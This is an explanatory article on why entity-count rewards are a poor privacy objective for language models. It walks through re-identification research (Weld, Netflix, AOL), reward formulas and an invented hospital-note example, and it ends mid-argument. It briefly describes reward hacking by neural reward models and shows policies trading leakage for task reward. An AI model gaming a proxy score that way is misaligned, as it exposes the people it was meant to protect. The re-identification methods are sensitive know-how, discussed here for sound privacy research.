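# Why entity-removal rewards fail as privacy objectives for language model outputs

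## What is an entity-removal reward?

An entity-removal reward is a score for training language models. It rises as fewer of the names, places, dates and other listed items in a source text appear in the model's output. Developers use it, usually alongside other scores, to teach a model to rewrite or summarise text about people without exposing them. The idea comes from de-identification, an older practice of breaking the link between data and the person they describe. A high score may not mean that the person is protected, which depends largely on what the score counts.

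A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one (Miranda, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2024, *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models*). If the text so far includes a patient's name, that name is among the more likely outputs.

### Where an output can expose someone

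One use of entity removal is rewriting text for release. Mouhammad, Daxenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing on Sensitive Data with Privacy-Preserving Text Rewriting*, wanted online workers to label flight enquiries, voice-assistant commands and the titles of hotel reviews. Before posting the texts, they replaced the names of people, locations, dates and times with tags. This barely reduced the quality of the labels, whose agreement with the reference labels ranged from 0.93 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers noted that this kind of removal offers no privacy guarantee and no way to quantify the remaining risk. They used a fixed program, whereas Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting*, trained a language model to do a similar job on tweets and reviews, with an entity-removal term in its reward.

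Prompts raise the same problem, since whatever a user types into a chatbot goes to the company that runs it. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) puts a small, trusted model between the user and a stronger model run by an outside company. The small model writes a new prompt with less private information, the outside model answers it, and the small model combines the answer with the original request. Leakage is the share of the user's listed private items that still appear in the new prompt. In tests on real chatbot queries, which held about three such items each, the best version kept answer quality high for 85.5% of queries, with leakage of 7.5%. *Privacy-R1* (2025) and *Need to Know* (2026) have since applied reinforcement learning to similar tasks, with penalties for private information that gets through.

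Hughes, Ma and Aletras (2024), in *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?*, asked six models to summarize hospital notes and refugee decisions. Personal details had already been removed from the public versions of these documents, so the researchers first had a model add invented ones. The six models frequently included personal details in their summaries, even when the prompt told them to leave them out. Two doctors who wrote private summaries of 74 of the hospital notes did much better.

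### Scoring a rewrite

Take an invented hospital note, the baker example:

> Maria Keller, 34, was admitted to Northfield General on 3 March 2026 after a fall at the bakery she runs in Ashby. She had a kidney transplant at 19.

A model rewrites it for release:

> A 34-year-old woman who runs a bakery was admitted in early March after a fall. She had a kidney transplant at 19.

To score the rewrite, a program must first find the entities in the source, a task called named entity recognition. An entity here is a stretch of text that a detector assigns to a listed category, such as person, organisation, place or date. A typical detector labels each word in a sentence as part of a person's name, a place name or a date, or as none of these. Developers train it on hand-labelled text and often add search patterns for items with a fixed format, such as phone numbers.

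On familiar material this works very well. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022), in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, cite detectors that score above 0.98 out of 1 on a standard collection of 1,304 patient records. Court judgments gave more trouble. There the team ran spaCy, a widely used detector, together with some handwritten rules, and had law students check the result. About 24% of the entity mentions in the finished collection were ones that the students had corrected or added. (That isn't a pure error rate, because the students worked from a wider list of categories than such detectors normally use.)

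The detector's categories determine which details about the baker it marks. A detector for persons, organisations, places and dates marks "Maria Keller", "Northfield General", "3 March 2026" and "Ashby" in the source. It does not mark the two ages, because Pilán and colleagues class ages and job titles as demographic attributes, a category this detector lacks. It also leaves "the bakery" unmarked, because the bakery has no proper name.

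The generic entity-removal reward is one minus the share of source entities that survive. Write $E(x)$ for the set of entities that the detector finds in the source $x$, and $y$ for the output:

$$R(x,y) = 1 - \frac{|\{e \in E(x) : e \text{ appears in } y\}|}{|E(x)|}$$

Under exact string matching, an entity survives only if the same characters appear in the output. "Early March" doesn't match "3 March 2026", so the date counts as removed, although a reader still learns most of it. None of the four entities survives in the rewrite, so the reward is $1 - 0/4 = 1$, the maximum. A word-for-word copy of the note would score 0, and a rewrite that kept only "Ashby" or only "Maria Keller" would score 0.75.

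A blank page would also score 1, so developers pair the term with some measure of utility, meaning how well the output still serves its purpose. Shi and colleagues, for instance, add a score for closeness of meaning to the source, along with terms for length, format and writing style. Published formulas differ in such details, but many use recognisably the same count of surviving items.

### From a score to a trained model

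Reinforcement learning turns the score into a change in the model. Researchers call the model in this role the policy. In a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several outputs for the same input, and a reward function scores each one. The training program then compares every score with the average of its group. As *COPO* (2025) describes the update, outputs above the average become likelier and outputs below it become less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives the size of the push, known as the advantage, for output $i$ with reward $r_i$:

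$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of outputs in the group and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

Suppose the policy writes four versions of the baker note. The first drops all four entities and scores 1. The second keeps only the town and the third keeps only the hospital, so each scores 0.75. The fourth keeps both and scores 0.5. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first version more likely and the fourth less likely, and leaves the other two about as likely as before. Over thousands of notes, the policy moves towards the kinds of rewriting that score well. The entity count is the only information about privacy that the policy gets from this reward term.

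### Leaks from the text and leaks from memory

The formula compares an output with one source text, so it concerns leaks from the context, the text in front of the model at the time. Language models can also memorise passages of their training data and later reproduce them for users who never had access to the originals. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, treat these as different kinds of incident and list others, such as a model inferring someone's age or location from innocuous text. They reviewed 1,322 papers on privacy in AI from 2016 to 2025. About 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection of chats. The remaining 8% covered leakage from the context through AI agents, inference of personal attributes, and the piecing together of scattered public facts.

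Leaking a name from the source text is easy to confuse with leaking one from the training data. Shi and colleagues treat overlap between the entities in the source and the rewrite as a sign of "memorization of the training data", but the model can produce that overlap by copying names from the source. The reward can also miss a name that the model did memorize. Suppose a hospital trained a rewriting model on its own notes, and the model later put Maria Keller's name into the rewrite of another patient's note. The entity-removal reward for that rewrite would not fall, because her name was not among the entities in that source.

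A model can also leak context without copying any string from it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tests for this using facts that chatbot providers store about their users, such as a pregnancy. The experimenters place a random selection of these facts in the model's context, give it a task, and check whether the output reveals that a particular fact was present. The model may answer differently because of the pregnancy even if it never mentions it.

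### Why developers like the score

Entity-removal rewards are appealing largely because they are easy to compute at scale. A training run needs a score for every output the policy writes. DeepSeek-AI trained one of its reasoning models on 512 outputs per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million outputs. A hospital's privacy officer could not read that many rewrites, but a detector and a string search can process them on ordinary hardware. Li and colleagues, whose version uses a language model to judge whether each private item is present, also call the measurement simple once the list of items exists.

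The score is also repeatable. With a fixed detector, the same source and output always get the same number, so laboratories can compare results and developers can tell whether a change helped. Researchers use close relatives of the score to evaluate finished systems for the same reason. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) measures privacy as recall, the fraction of annotated personal items that a system removes, and uses a program to count the items that remain. It then describes text with high recall as "effectively free of personal information", which is a much stronger claim than the count supports. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) states that measures of this family cover only explicit mentions and miss whatever an attacker could infer from the rest of the text.

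DeepSeek-AI gives another reason to prefer rules to learned judges. It avoided neural reward models (networks trained to grade outputs) for its reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking, where a policy raises its score without doing the job better. Retraining the graders would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process. This is a decent argument for a plain count, but it applies only partly to privacy. DeepSeek-AI's rule checked directly for what it wanted, a correct answer to a mathematics problem, whereas the absence of four strings from a hospital note is at best a proxy for what the hospital wants.

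Finally, the score resembles some privacy rules, such as HIPAA's Safe Harbor method for US health records, which list the items to remove. In *De-Identifying Government Datasets*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, Garfinkel, Near and colleagues (2023) write that such prescriptive standards are relatively easy to follow and greatly reduce uncertainty for data owners. They add that there is typically no mathematical proof that following the list produces the intended privacy. Still, a score that pushes a model to drop full names and patient numbers does some good, because anyone could use those details to find the person.

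### Identifiers and disclosure

Specialists in disclosure control, the practice of safely publishing data about people, sort details by how they can identify or harm a person, rather than by grammar or category. A direct identifier, such as a full name or patient number, points to one person by itself. A quasi-identifier, such as an age, place or date, applies to many people but helps to single one out when combined with others. A sensitive attribute, such as a diagnosis, could harm someone if others learned it. Garfinkel and colleagues, following an international standard, say that whether a detail is a direct identifier depends on its setting, including what outsiders already know. The name "Maria Keller" probably identifies one person in Ashby but may well fit dozens in a large country.

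Entities and identifiers overlap only partly. Pilán and colleagues found that a substantial proportion of the items detectors normally remove could have stayed in the court judgments without noticeably affecting anyone's risk. They also note that there is no limit to the possible types of quasi-identifier, so no fixed set of categories can cover them. In the baker example, the rewrite removes one direct identifier (the name) and three quasi-identifiers (the hospital, the town and the exact date). It keeps her sex, age and trade, the rough date and the fall. It also keeps the transplant, which is a sensitive attribute and also a quasi-identifier for anyone who already knows she had one.

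Two kinds of disclosure are now possible. Identity disclosure happens when an attacker, meaning anyone trying to identify someone, learns whom a text is about. A customer who remembers that the baker was away in March might identify the baker and so learn about the transplant. Attribute disclosure happens when an attacker learns a fact about a person, whether or not the attacker matches the text to a name. Pilán and colleagues give the example of a set of court judgments in which everyone of a certain nationality received the same verdict. Anyone who knows that a person of that nationality is in the set knows that person's verdict, without knowing which judgment is theirs. The same could happen in Ashby if the hospital released notes on three 34-year-old women it admitted that March, all of whom had had a transplant. A neighbour who knew that Keller was one of them would learn about her transplant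 without having to work out which note was hers.

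## How can someone be identified without a name?

The usual way to identify the person in a nameless record is linkage, which means matching the record to a second source that has names, using details the two share. Suppose a hospital releases its records without names but leaves in each patient's postcode, birth date and sex. An attacker obtains a list, such as an electoral roll, that gives the same three details next to each name, and uses a program to find entries that match on all three. If a record matches exactly one person on the list, the attacker attaches that person's name to it and so learns their diagnosis and everything else in the record.

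### The governor of Massachusetts

On 18 May 1996 William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, collapsed at a graduation ceremony and spent a night in hospital (Barth-Jones, 2012, *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*). His records were in hospital data that a state insurance agency had released to researchers without names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, where Weld lived. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code (the US postal code), birth date and sex. Sweeney (2002) reports in *k-anonymity* that six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three who lived in his ZIP code.

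In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) used 1990 census data to estimate how many other people were this exposed. She compared the number of people in each area with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. For ages 25 to 34, there are 2 × 365 × 10 = 7,300 combinations. If a ZIP code had no more than 7,300 residents of those ages, she counted all of them as likely to be unique; otherwise she counted none. By this rule, 87% of Americans were likely to be unique on ZIP code, sex and birth date. The figure was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county.

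The 87% became famous, but it is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got 63% from the 2000 census. The newer data doesn't explain the gap, because he got only 61% for 1990. His method differs in that it allows for coincidence. Birthdays don't spread themselves evenly over the calendar, so some people share one even when there are plenty of free dates. If $n$ people in an area have the same sex and birth year, the expected number who share their birthday with none of the others is

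$$n\left(\frac{364}{365}\right)^{n-1}$$

In a ZIP code with 5,000 people aged 25 to 34, or 250 of each sex at each age, Sweeney's rule counts all 5,000 as unique, while Golle's formula counts only about half. In crowded areas her rule errs the other way, counting nobody as unique where some people are. These opposite errors may be why the two county estimates (18% and 15%) are so close.

Golle could not explain why his estimate differed from Sweeney's. He lacked details of her method, and suspected that the 1990 tables for ZIP codes gave ages too coarsely. In *Risk assessment server*, Sweeney cites a later analysis by Malin and colleagues that attributed the gap to "model artifacts" and found that it disappears for groups of five or more. Golle's is the better estimate of strict uniqueness, and it still implies that most people in the country are unique.

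Much of the risk of identification comes from the exact birth date. When Golle replaced it with the year of birth, the share of people with a unique combination of these details fell from 63% to 0.2%, and the typical person under 50 shared a ZIP code, sex and birth year with about 200 others. The rewrite of the baker's note gives her age, not her birth date, so she would be fairly safe on those details alone, but it also gives her trade.

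Sweeney later tested whether the three details could identify volunteers who had put their DNA data online, as Schneier (2013) reports in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*. Of the 579 who had given a ZIP code, birth date and sex, her team matched 241, or 42%, to names using voter rolls and other public records. The project that held the data confirmed 97% of those names, counting nicknames as correct.

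### Is it the right person?

The Cambridge voter list held 54,805 people, about 55% of the city's population, so an unregistered man could have shared Governor Weld's ZIP code and birth date without appearing on it. Barth-Jones based his criticism of the case on this gap. He estimated that 150 to 175 men of Weld's age lived in the ZIP code, which gives only a 62% to 66% chance that none of the others had Weld's birthday. In his view, the news coverage had identified Weld. Reporters had already published the hospital, the date and the diagnosis (influenza), and anyone could check these details against the hospital record.

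Barth-Jones's percentages look too low, though, because they appear to count every man of the right age, including the registered men whom the voter list had already ruled out. He estimates that 35% of the city's adults were missing from the list. At that rate, about 61 of the 174 men would be missing, and the chance that none of them shared Weld's birthday would rise to about 85%. He is still right that the list alone could not make the match certain.

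A record is unique in a sample if no other record there has the same details, and unique in the population if nobody else has them. An attacker can be sure of a match only if the record is unique in the population. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) gives an imaginary case. A health insurer publishes records without names on 1,000 of its 100,000 customers in California. An employer finds exactly one that fits an employee, a man in a certain Berkeley ZIP code who was born on 2 January 1968 and has breast cancer. The insurer replies that the record could belong to any of the 99,000 customers it left out.

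Rocher and colleagues answer the insurer by calculating how likely the match is to be correct. Let $p$ be the probability that a randomly chosen person has all the details in the record, and $n$ the size of the population. Given that one person fits, the chance that nobody else does is

$$\xi = (1-p)^{n-1}$$

If one other person fits as well, the attacker still has one chance in two of naming the right one. With two others it is one in three, and so on. Averaging over these possibilities gives the chance that a match is correct:

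$$\kappa = \frac{1-(1-p)^n}{np}$$

From Weld's ZIP code, birth date and sex, the researchers estimated a 58% chance that he was unique in the population and a 77% chance that a record matched to him was really his. If the hospital data had also included that he had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

Finding $p$ is difficult because a detailed combination may appear once in the sample or not at all, so counting it there is an unreliable way to estimate how common it is. Rocher and colleagues therefore fit a statistical model called a Gaussian copula. It estimates how common each value is by itself and how strongly each pair of attributes is associated, then uses these estimates to calculate how common the whole combination should be.

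They tested the model on 210 populations built from census and survey data, where they could check who really was unique. For the US census populations, they trained it on 1% of the people. When it put someone's chance of being unique above 95%, that person turned out not to be unique about 5% of the time. They also estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. The method assumes that the released records are a random sample. Hospital patients are not a random sample, but the researchers suggest ways to correct for that. Even so, the insurer's reply looks weak when a record holds more than a few details.

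### The sum for the baker

The same calculation works for the rewritten hospital note, which describes a 34-year-old woman who runs a bakery. Suppose the attacker knows which hospital released it, and that the hospital serves a region of 200,000 people. Half of them are women, 1 in 80 is aged 34, and 1 in 2,500 runs a bakery (all these figures are invented). The expected number of other people who fit by chance is

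$$200{,}000 \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{80} \times \frac{1}{2{,}500} = 0.5$$

When $p$ is very small, $(1-p)^{n-1}$ is almost exactly $e^{-np}$, so the chance that nobody else fits is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. In that case the matching population ($k$), the number of people who fit everything the text reveals, is 1. The formula for $\kappa$ gives a 79% chance that a match to Maria Keller is correct, yet the rewrite still earns the maximum reward.

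Privacy researchers often do this calculation in bits. One bit of information halves the number of candidates, so a detail that fits 1 person in $m$ provides $\log_2 m$ bits. Keller's sex provides 1 bit, her age 6.3 and her trade 11.3, for a total of 18.6. Singling out one person among 200,000 takes $\log_2 200{,}000$, or 17.6 bits. The note provides one bit more than that, so the expected number of chance matches is one half. Cook, in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, calculates 29.7 bits for ZIP code, sex and birth date, compared with the 28 to 29 needed to single out one person in the whole United States. A surplus this small makes it plausible that most people are unique, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular person is.

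Multiplying the fractions, like adding the bits, assumes that the details are independent. For the baker, this means that 34-year-olds run bakeries as often as people of any other age, and women as often as men. The first assumption is false, because children don't run bakeries. Suppose that all bakery owners are between 25 and 64, that half the population is in that range, and that everyone in it is equally likely to run a bakery regardless of age. A 34-year-old is then twice as likely to run one as first assumed. The expected number of chance matches doubles to 1, and the probability that nobody else fits drops to 37%. If instead age makes no difference but women run only a quarter of the bakeries, the expected number falls to 0.25 and the probability rises to 78%.

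Location can distort the calculation much more. Sweeney describes a Chicago ZIP code that was mainly a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65. Someone relying on national figures would expect many 40-year-olds to live there. This is why Rocher and colleagues' model estimates how attributes correlate as well as how common each one is.

An attacker could find Keller without this arithmetic. In the invented figures, only 80 people in the region run a bakery, which is a very small population. A business register or the shops' own websites would supply most of their names, and a local newspaper or a birthday post might supply an age. Barth-Jones doubts that a lone attacker could compile a complete register of a city, but he accepts that someone with local knowledge might compile one for a small population.

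An attacker who finds a 34-year-old woman among them can check the match against the rest of the note, much as anyone could check Weld's record against the news reports. If her shop closed in early March, the match is very probably right, and the attacker learns about her transplant from the last sentence of the note. The attacker didn't use that sentence to find her, and the public sources need not have mentioned the transplant.

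### Data with no obvious identifying fields

A careful publisher would at least think to worry about postcode, birth date, sex and occupation, but other data has no such short list of identifying details. In October 2006 the film rental company Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with the date of each, for a competition to improve its recommendations. It told the public that it had removed all identifying information about customers, and that even people who knew their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data.

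Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that someone who knows a few of a subscriber's film ratings can often find that subscriber's record in data without names. Each subscriber has rated only a small fraction of the thousands of films, so two subscribers rarely have similar lists. The researchers picked records at random and gave their algorithm a few ratings from each, with approximate dates and some deliberate errors. The algorithm scored every record in the data by how well it fitted these ratings, giving more weight to films that few people had rated. It declared a match only if the best score beat the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores, and otherwise reported no match.

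Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of the records, even when two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68% of the records. Even without dates, an attacker who had ratings for eight films outside the 500 most popular, six of them correct, could single out 84% of subscribers.

Netflix had released only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, so a matching record might have belonged to someone similar to the target, whose own record was not released. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested for this by deleting the target's record and running the search again. With high probability, the algorithm then correctly reported no match. In data this sparse, a record that is very different from all the others in a large sample is very probably different from all the others in the full data too.

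These experiments drew the attacker's clues from the Netflix data itself. For a more realistic test, the researchers compared the Netflix data with public ratings by a few dozen users of the film website IMDb. They found two very strong matches. The best record was 28 standard deviations ahead of the next in one case and 15 in the other. They had no way to confirm either match, and the sample was too small to estimate how many subscribers an attacker could name in practice. The matches still show what an attacker could learn, since one user's private ratings included strong opinions on political documentaries such as *Fahrenheit 9/11*, which the user had not rated in public.

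No single rating identified these people, and most of the films had hundreds or thousands of other viewers. Narayanan and Shmatikov concluded that nobody can sort attributes in advance into identifying and harmless ones, because anything an attacker knows about a person can help to find that person's record. This is a problem for schemes such as k-anonymity, in which someone must first choose the quasi-identifiers and then ensure that every combination of their values in the data matches at least $k$ records.

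Search histories can also identify people. In August 2006, the internet company AOL released some 20 million queries from more than half a million users, with a number in place of each name. *New York Times* reporters, quoted in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (Schneier, 2006), followed the queries of user 4417749, who had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in a particular subdivision, and several people called Arnold. The queries led them to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that the searches were hers. Many of her other searches were about her friends' illnesses.

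The AOL case is weaker evidence against entity removal than the Netflix one, because a detector would have marked the town and the surname, which AOL had left in. But it shows how details accumulate. Thousands of people might search for a landscaper in Lilburn, and thousands elsewhere for someone called Arnold. Far fewer would do both and also look up house sales in that one subdivision. Scoring each query separately would miss the combined effect.

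### The same words, different risks

How much the baker's rewrite reveals depends heavily on who reads it. The table repeats the calculation for attackers who know different things about where she lives. It uses an invented country of 60 million people and a population of 8,000 for Ashby.

| What the attacker knows | People to choose from | Expected chance matches | Chance nobody else fits | Chance a match is correct |
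|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country | 60,000,000 | 150 | almost 0 | under 1% |
| The region | 200,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 79% |
| The town | 8,000 | 0.02 | 98% | 99% |

The text and its entity-removal reward of 1 are the same in every row. Removing "Ashby" from the note protects Keller from a stranger who has no other clue to where she lives, but not from a neighbour who recognises the fall.

The score also doesn't reflect changes in the text that greatly affect how easily someone can be identified. If the model also deleted the words about the bakery, the expected number of chance matches in the region would rise from 0.5 to 1,250, but the reward would stay at 1. How much the word "bakery" narrows the search depends on the context. In a set of notes about members of a bakers' association, it would rule out almost nobody.

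The risk that a detail such as birth date will identify someone depends on the other details it is combined with, the population, and what the attacker knows. Barth-Jones calculates that about 6% of the thousand or so 20-year-old men in Weld's ZIP code, which is full of students, would have had a birth date that no other man there shared. For men of Weld's age, the figure was about ten times as high. A program that examines only the words of the source and the output has no information about the population or the attacker.

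### Were the famous attacks too easy?

Many of the best-known attacks were on data that its publishers had barely protected. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 published attacks that actually re-identified people. On average, the attacks re-identified about 26% of the records, with a plausible range of 5% to 48%. Only two of the 14 were on data de-identified to a recognised standard. One of those two used health records that met HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard, and it correctly identified 2 people out of about 15,000.

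Weld's data fell far short of the Safe Harbor standard because it kept full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes. Safe Harbor allows only the year of birth and, at most, the first three digits of the ZIP code. Barth-Jones calculates that under those rules Weld would have been one of 7,300 men with the same details. He also cites Sweeney's 2007 testimony that only 0.04% of Americans would be identifiable from year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code.

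This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that de-identification always fails, but it has limits. El Emam and colleagues call the evidence insufficient to show how well de-identification works, since it includes so few attacks on properly protected data and unpublished attempts could easily shift the average. They also have an interest in the question, though that doesn't make their count of attacks wrong. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) discloses that all four authors do paid consulting on de-identification and that El Emam founded a company called Privacy Analytics.

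The review gives developers little reason to rely on an entity count. In most of the attacks, the publisher had removed names and other direct identifiers, and the attackers still succeeded. El Emam and colleagues object that the Netflix data contained dates, which Safe Harbor forbids, but Narayanan and Shmatikov's results without dates suggest that deleting the dates would not have been enough. The review also provides little evidence about prose. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* notes that none of the review's six attacks on health data involved clinical text.

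Prose can include details that a list written for tables of records does not mention. The baker's rewrite breaks only one of the specific rules on the Safe Harbor list, the rule on dates, because it keeps "early March". If it said "in 2026" instead, it would break none of them. The calculation for the region would still give 0.5, because it never used the date. The list ends with a catch-all for any other unique identifying characteristic, which might cover "runs a bakery", but deciding whether it does would require an estimate of how many 34-year-old women in the region run one.

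*Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* describes an attack that used housing characteristics as well as demographics to identify people in environmental health study data that met the standard. Even after blurring birth years into ranges of 10 or 20 years, the researchers correctly named 1 of the 32 participants in one community and narrowed a few others down to fewer than five names each. They had no success in two other communities. One person in 32 is weak evidence, but it is a far higher rate than 2 in 15,000.

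## What happens when a model is trained on an entity count?

A model trained on an entity count can change any of the wording in a note, whereas an editor who deletes the names usually leaves the rest alone. Training favours whatever wording scores best, so a flaw in the count that only occasionally misgrades a finished text can affect every text the trained model writes. Three published scores show how developers have used the count.

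### PAPILLON, Privacy-R1 and the style-aware rewriter

The earliest is the leakage measure in PAPILLON, the system that puts a small trusted model between a user and an outside company's model. For a query with $n$ listed private items $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and a rewritten prompt $q'$, Li and colleagues define

$$\text{Leak}(q') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[p_j \text{ appears in } q']$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A language model judges whether each item appears.

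Li and colleagues tested the system on PUPA, a dataset they built from 901 real exchanges with ChatGPT and GPT-4. They chose job and visa applications, financial and company matters, and quoted emails, because people often write names and companies out in full there. GPT-4o-mini redacted each query, and the redacted items became the list of private information for that query. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) prints the list for a query from a user who wanted help thanking a woman called Sara for accommodating the user's disabilities. The list contains only "Sara" and two acronyms, so a rewritten prompt could mention the disabilities and still be scored as having zero leakage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that medical conditions are private but harder to extract.

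Li and colleagues tuned the small model's instructions and left the model itself unchanged. A program ran 200 trials of different instructions and kept those that scored best on

$$\frac{\text{Qual} - \text{Leak} + \text{Form}}{2}$$

where Qual is 1 if the final answer is as good as the target answer, and Form is 1 if the rewritten prompt is properly formed. The best version's 85.5% quality and 7.5% leakage came from this tuning; before it, the same small model managed 71.8% and 17.4%. With the smallest model, quality rose from 41.2% to 58.0%, but leakage also rose, from 27.8% to 39.3%. The formula allows this, because 17 points of quality outweigh 12 points of leakage.

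The researchers also paid five people to check the leakage judge on 50 rewritten prompts, and the majority agreed with it 86% of the time. But these people were checking each prompt against a list, so their agreement supports the count and is not evidence of whether a reader could work out who the user was.

Ziems and colleagues later used GRPO to train the model itself on PAPILLON's quality and leakage scores. The combined score rose from 76.2 to 83.9 for one model and from 78.3 to 83.3 for another. They report only the combined score, so the gain could come from better answers, less leakage or both. They did not test whether anyone could identify the users.

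In *Privacy-R1*, the policy doesn't rewrite anything. It reads the user's query and decides, sentence by sentence, whether to send each one to the outside model or keep it for the local one. Its reward is

$$R = \text{TaskGain} - \lambda \cdot (\text{PrivacyLeak})^2, \qquad \lambda = 5$$

TaskGain is 1 if a judge finds the final answer at least as good as the outside model's answer to the full query, and 0 otherwise. PrivacyLeak is the share of listed items that reach the outside model, and λ sets how heavily leakage counts.

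The researchers first trained the policy to imitate a cautious rule that keeps every sentence containing a listed item local, then trained it with reinforcement learning. They tested it on PUPA and on 204 medical conversations held out from a set of 1,020 to which GPT-5 had added invented names, hospitals, dates and record numbers. On the medical conversations, the trained policy scored 89.5% for quality and 5.1% for leakage, compared with 82.0% and 9.2% for PAPILLON using the same local model.

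The cautious rule alone, however, leaked only 2.5%, with quality of 70.5%, so reinforcement learning doubled the leakage in return for better answers. With the weakest local model, leakage rose from 3.5% to 18.2% and quality from 40.8% to 75.3%. The paper warns that the policy may still leak when the gain is large enough, and advises against using it where no exposure is acceptable.

In the rewriter that Shi and colleagues trained for tweets and reviews, the penalty is the share of the source's entities that reappear:

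$$\text{penalty} = -\frac{s}{m + \epsilon}$$

Here $m$ is the number of entities the detector finds in the source, $s$ is the number of those it finds again in the rewrite, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero (not the privacy budget of differential privacy). Apart from ε, this term is the generic entity-removal reward minus one. It is one of five terms in the reward. Another, for writing style, pushes unusual writing towards more common styles.

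About 8% of the source's entities remained in the trained rewriter's output. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell which of ten people had written a review. Its F1 score was 0.51 on Yelp reviews and 0.49 on IMDb reviews. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the classifier's answers that are right with the share of each author's texts it finds. Guessing among ten equally common authors would score about 0.1.) The classifier still did about five times as well as chance, even though the rewriter had removed most entities and its reward included a term aimed at style. However, choosing among ten candidates with many reviews by each is far easier than finding one person in a town.

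Results from the rival systems in the same study suggest that the number of entities kept is only loosely connected to how well a classifier recognises the author. On Yelp, a system that mainly alters style kept 80% of the entities, and the classifier scored 0.68 at recognising the author. A system that replaces words at random under a differential privacy guarantee kept 21%, and the classifier scored 0.66. These systems differ in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

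### A name costs as much as a date

All three scores give every listed item the same weight. Privacy-R1's reward makes it easy to calculate what this means for the baker. Suppose a longer version of the note mentions her name, the hospital, the date and the town in four separate sentences. If the policy sends one of those sentences to the outside model, the penalty is

$$5 \times \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^2 = 0.3125$$

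The reward for task success is 1, so a policy that needs the sentence to succeed gains about 0.69 by sending it. Sending it increases the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of success by more than 31 percentage points. The penalty is the same whether the sentence contains "Maria Keller" or "3 March 2026", although the name may identify her directly and the date applies to everyone admitted that day.

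The penalty also depends on how many other items the note contains. If a nurse added six follow-up dates to Keller's note, bringing it to ten listed items, the penalty for exposing her name would fall from 0.31 to 5 × (1/10)² = 0.05, though the danger to her would be no smaller. In that longer note, a policy could expose four items for a penalty of 0.8 and still gain more reward than it lost.

An entity count fails differently on the original two-sentence note, where it doesn't protect the most sensitive fact. All four entities are in the first sentence. The second, "She had a kidney transplant at 19", contains no name, place or calendar date, so the policy could send it to the outside model without penalty.

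Raising λ reduces leakage but doesn't correct the weights. When the researchers raised it from 1 to 20, leakage on the medical conversations fell from 15.5% to 1.2%, and quality fell from 90.1% to 79.2%. A higher λ increases the penalty for the harmless date as well as the name. Giving names a larger weight than dates would help, but no fixed table of weights can account for a date that identifies someone in a village but not in a city.

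Squaring the leakage was meant to penalize large leaks especially heavily, and in one respect it seems to have worked. With an unsquared penalty, 16.2% of test cases exposed more than 80% of the listed items, compared with 1.1% under the squared one. But a heavier penalty on large leaks doesn't explain the difference if λ was 5 in both runs, because the unsquared penalty is then larger at every leaked share between 0 and 1. At 80%, it is 4 and the squared penalty is 3.2. Since task success adds only 1 to the reward, a policy that had fully learned either reward would never leak that much.

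The difference may arise because, once more than half the items are exposed, each further item adds more to the squared penalty than to the unsquared one, so training pushes harder against leaks that are already large. Whatever the cause, the 16.2% result shows that trained policies can end up far from the best strategy under their own reward. Calculations like the one for Keller's name show which behaviour a reward favours, but a real policy may do better or worse.

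### A safer text can score lower

An entity count can also rank two texts in the wrong order. The rewrite from the first section, about the 34-year-old woman who runs a bakery, earns the maximum of 1. An attacker who knows which hospital released it would, on the earlier figures, have a 79% chance of being right in matching it to Maria Keller. Now take a much vaguer rewrite:

> A patient at Northfield General was treated after a fall.

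This sentence keeps one of the four entities, so it scores 0.75. If the hospital treats 3,000 people a year after falls (another invented figure), the sentence fits all of them. The attacker already knew the hospital, so they learn nothing from the penalised words.

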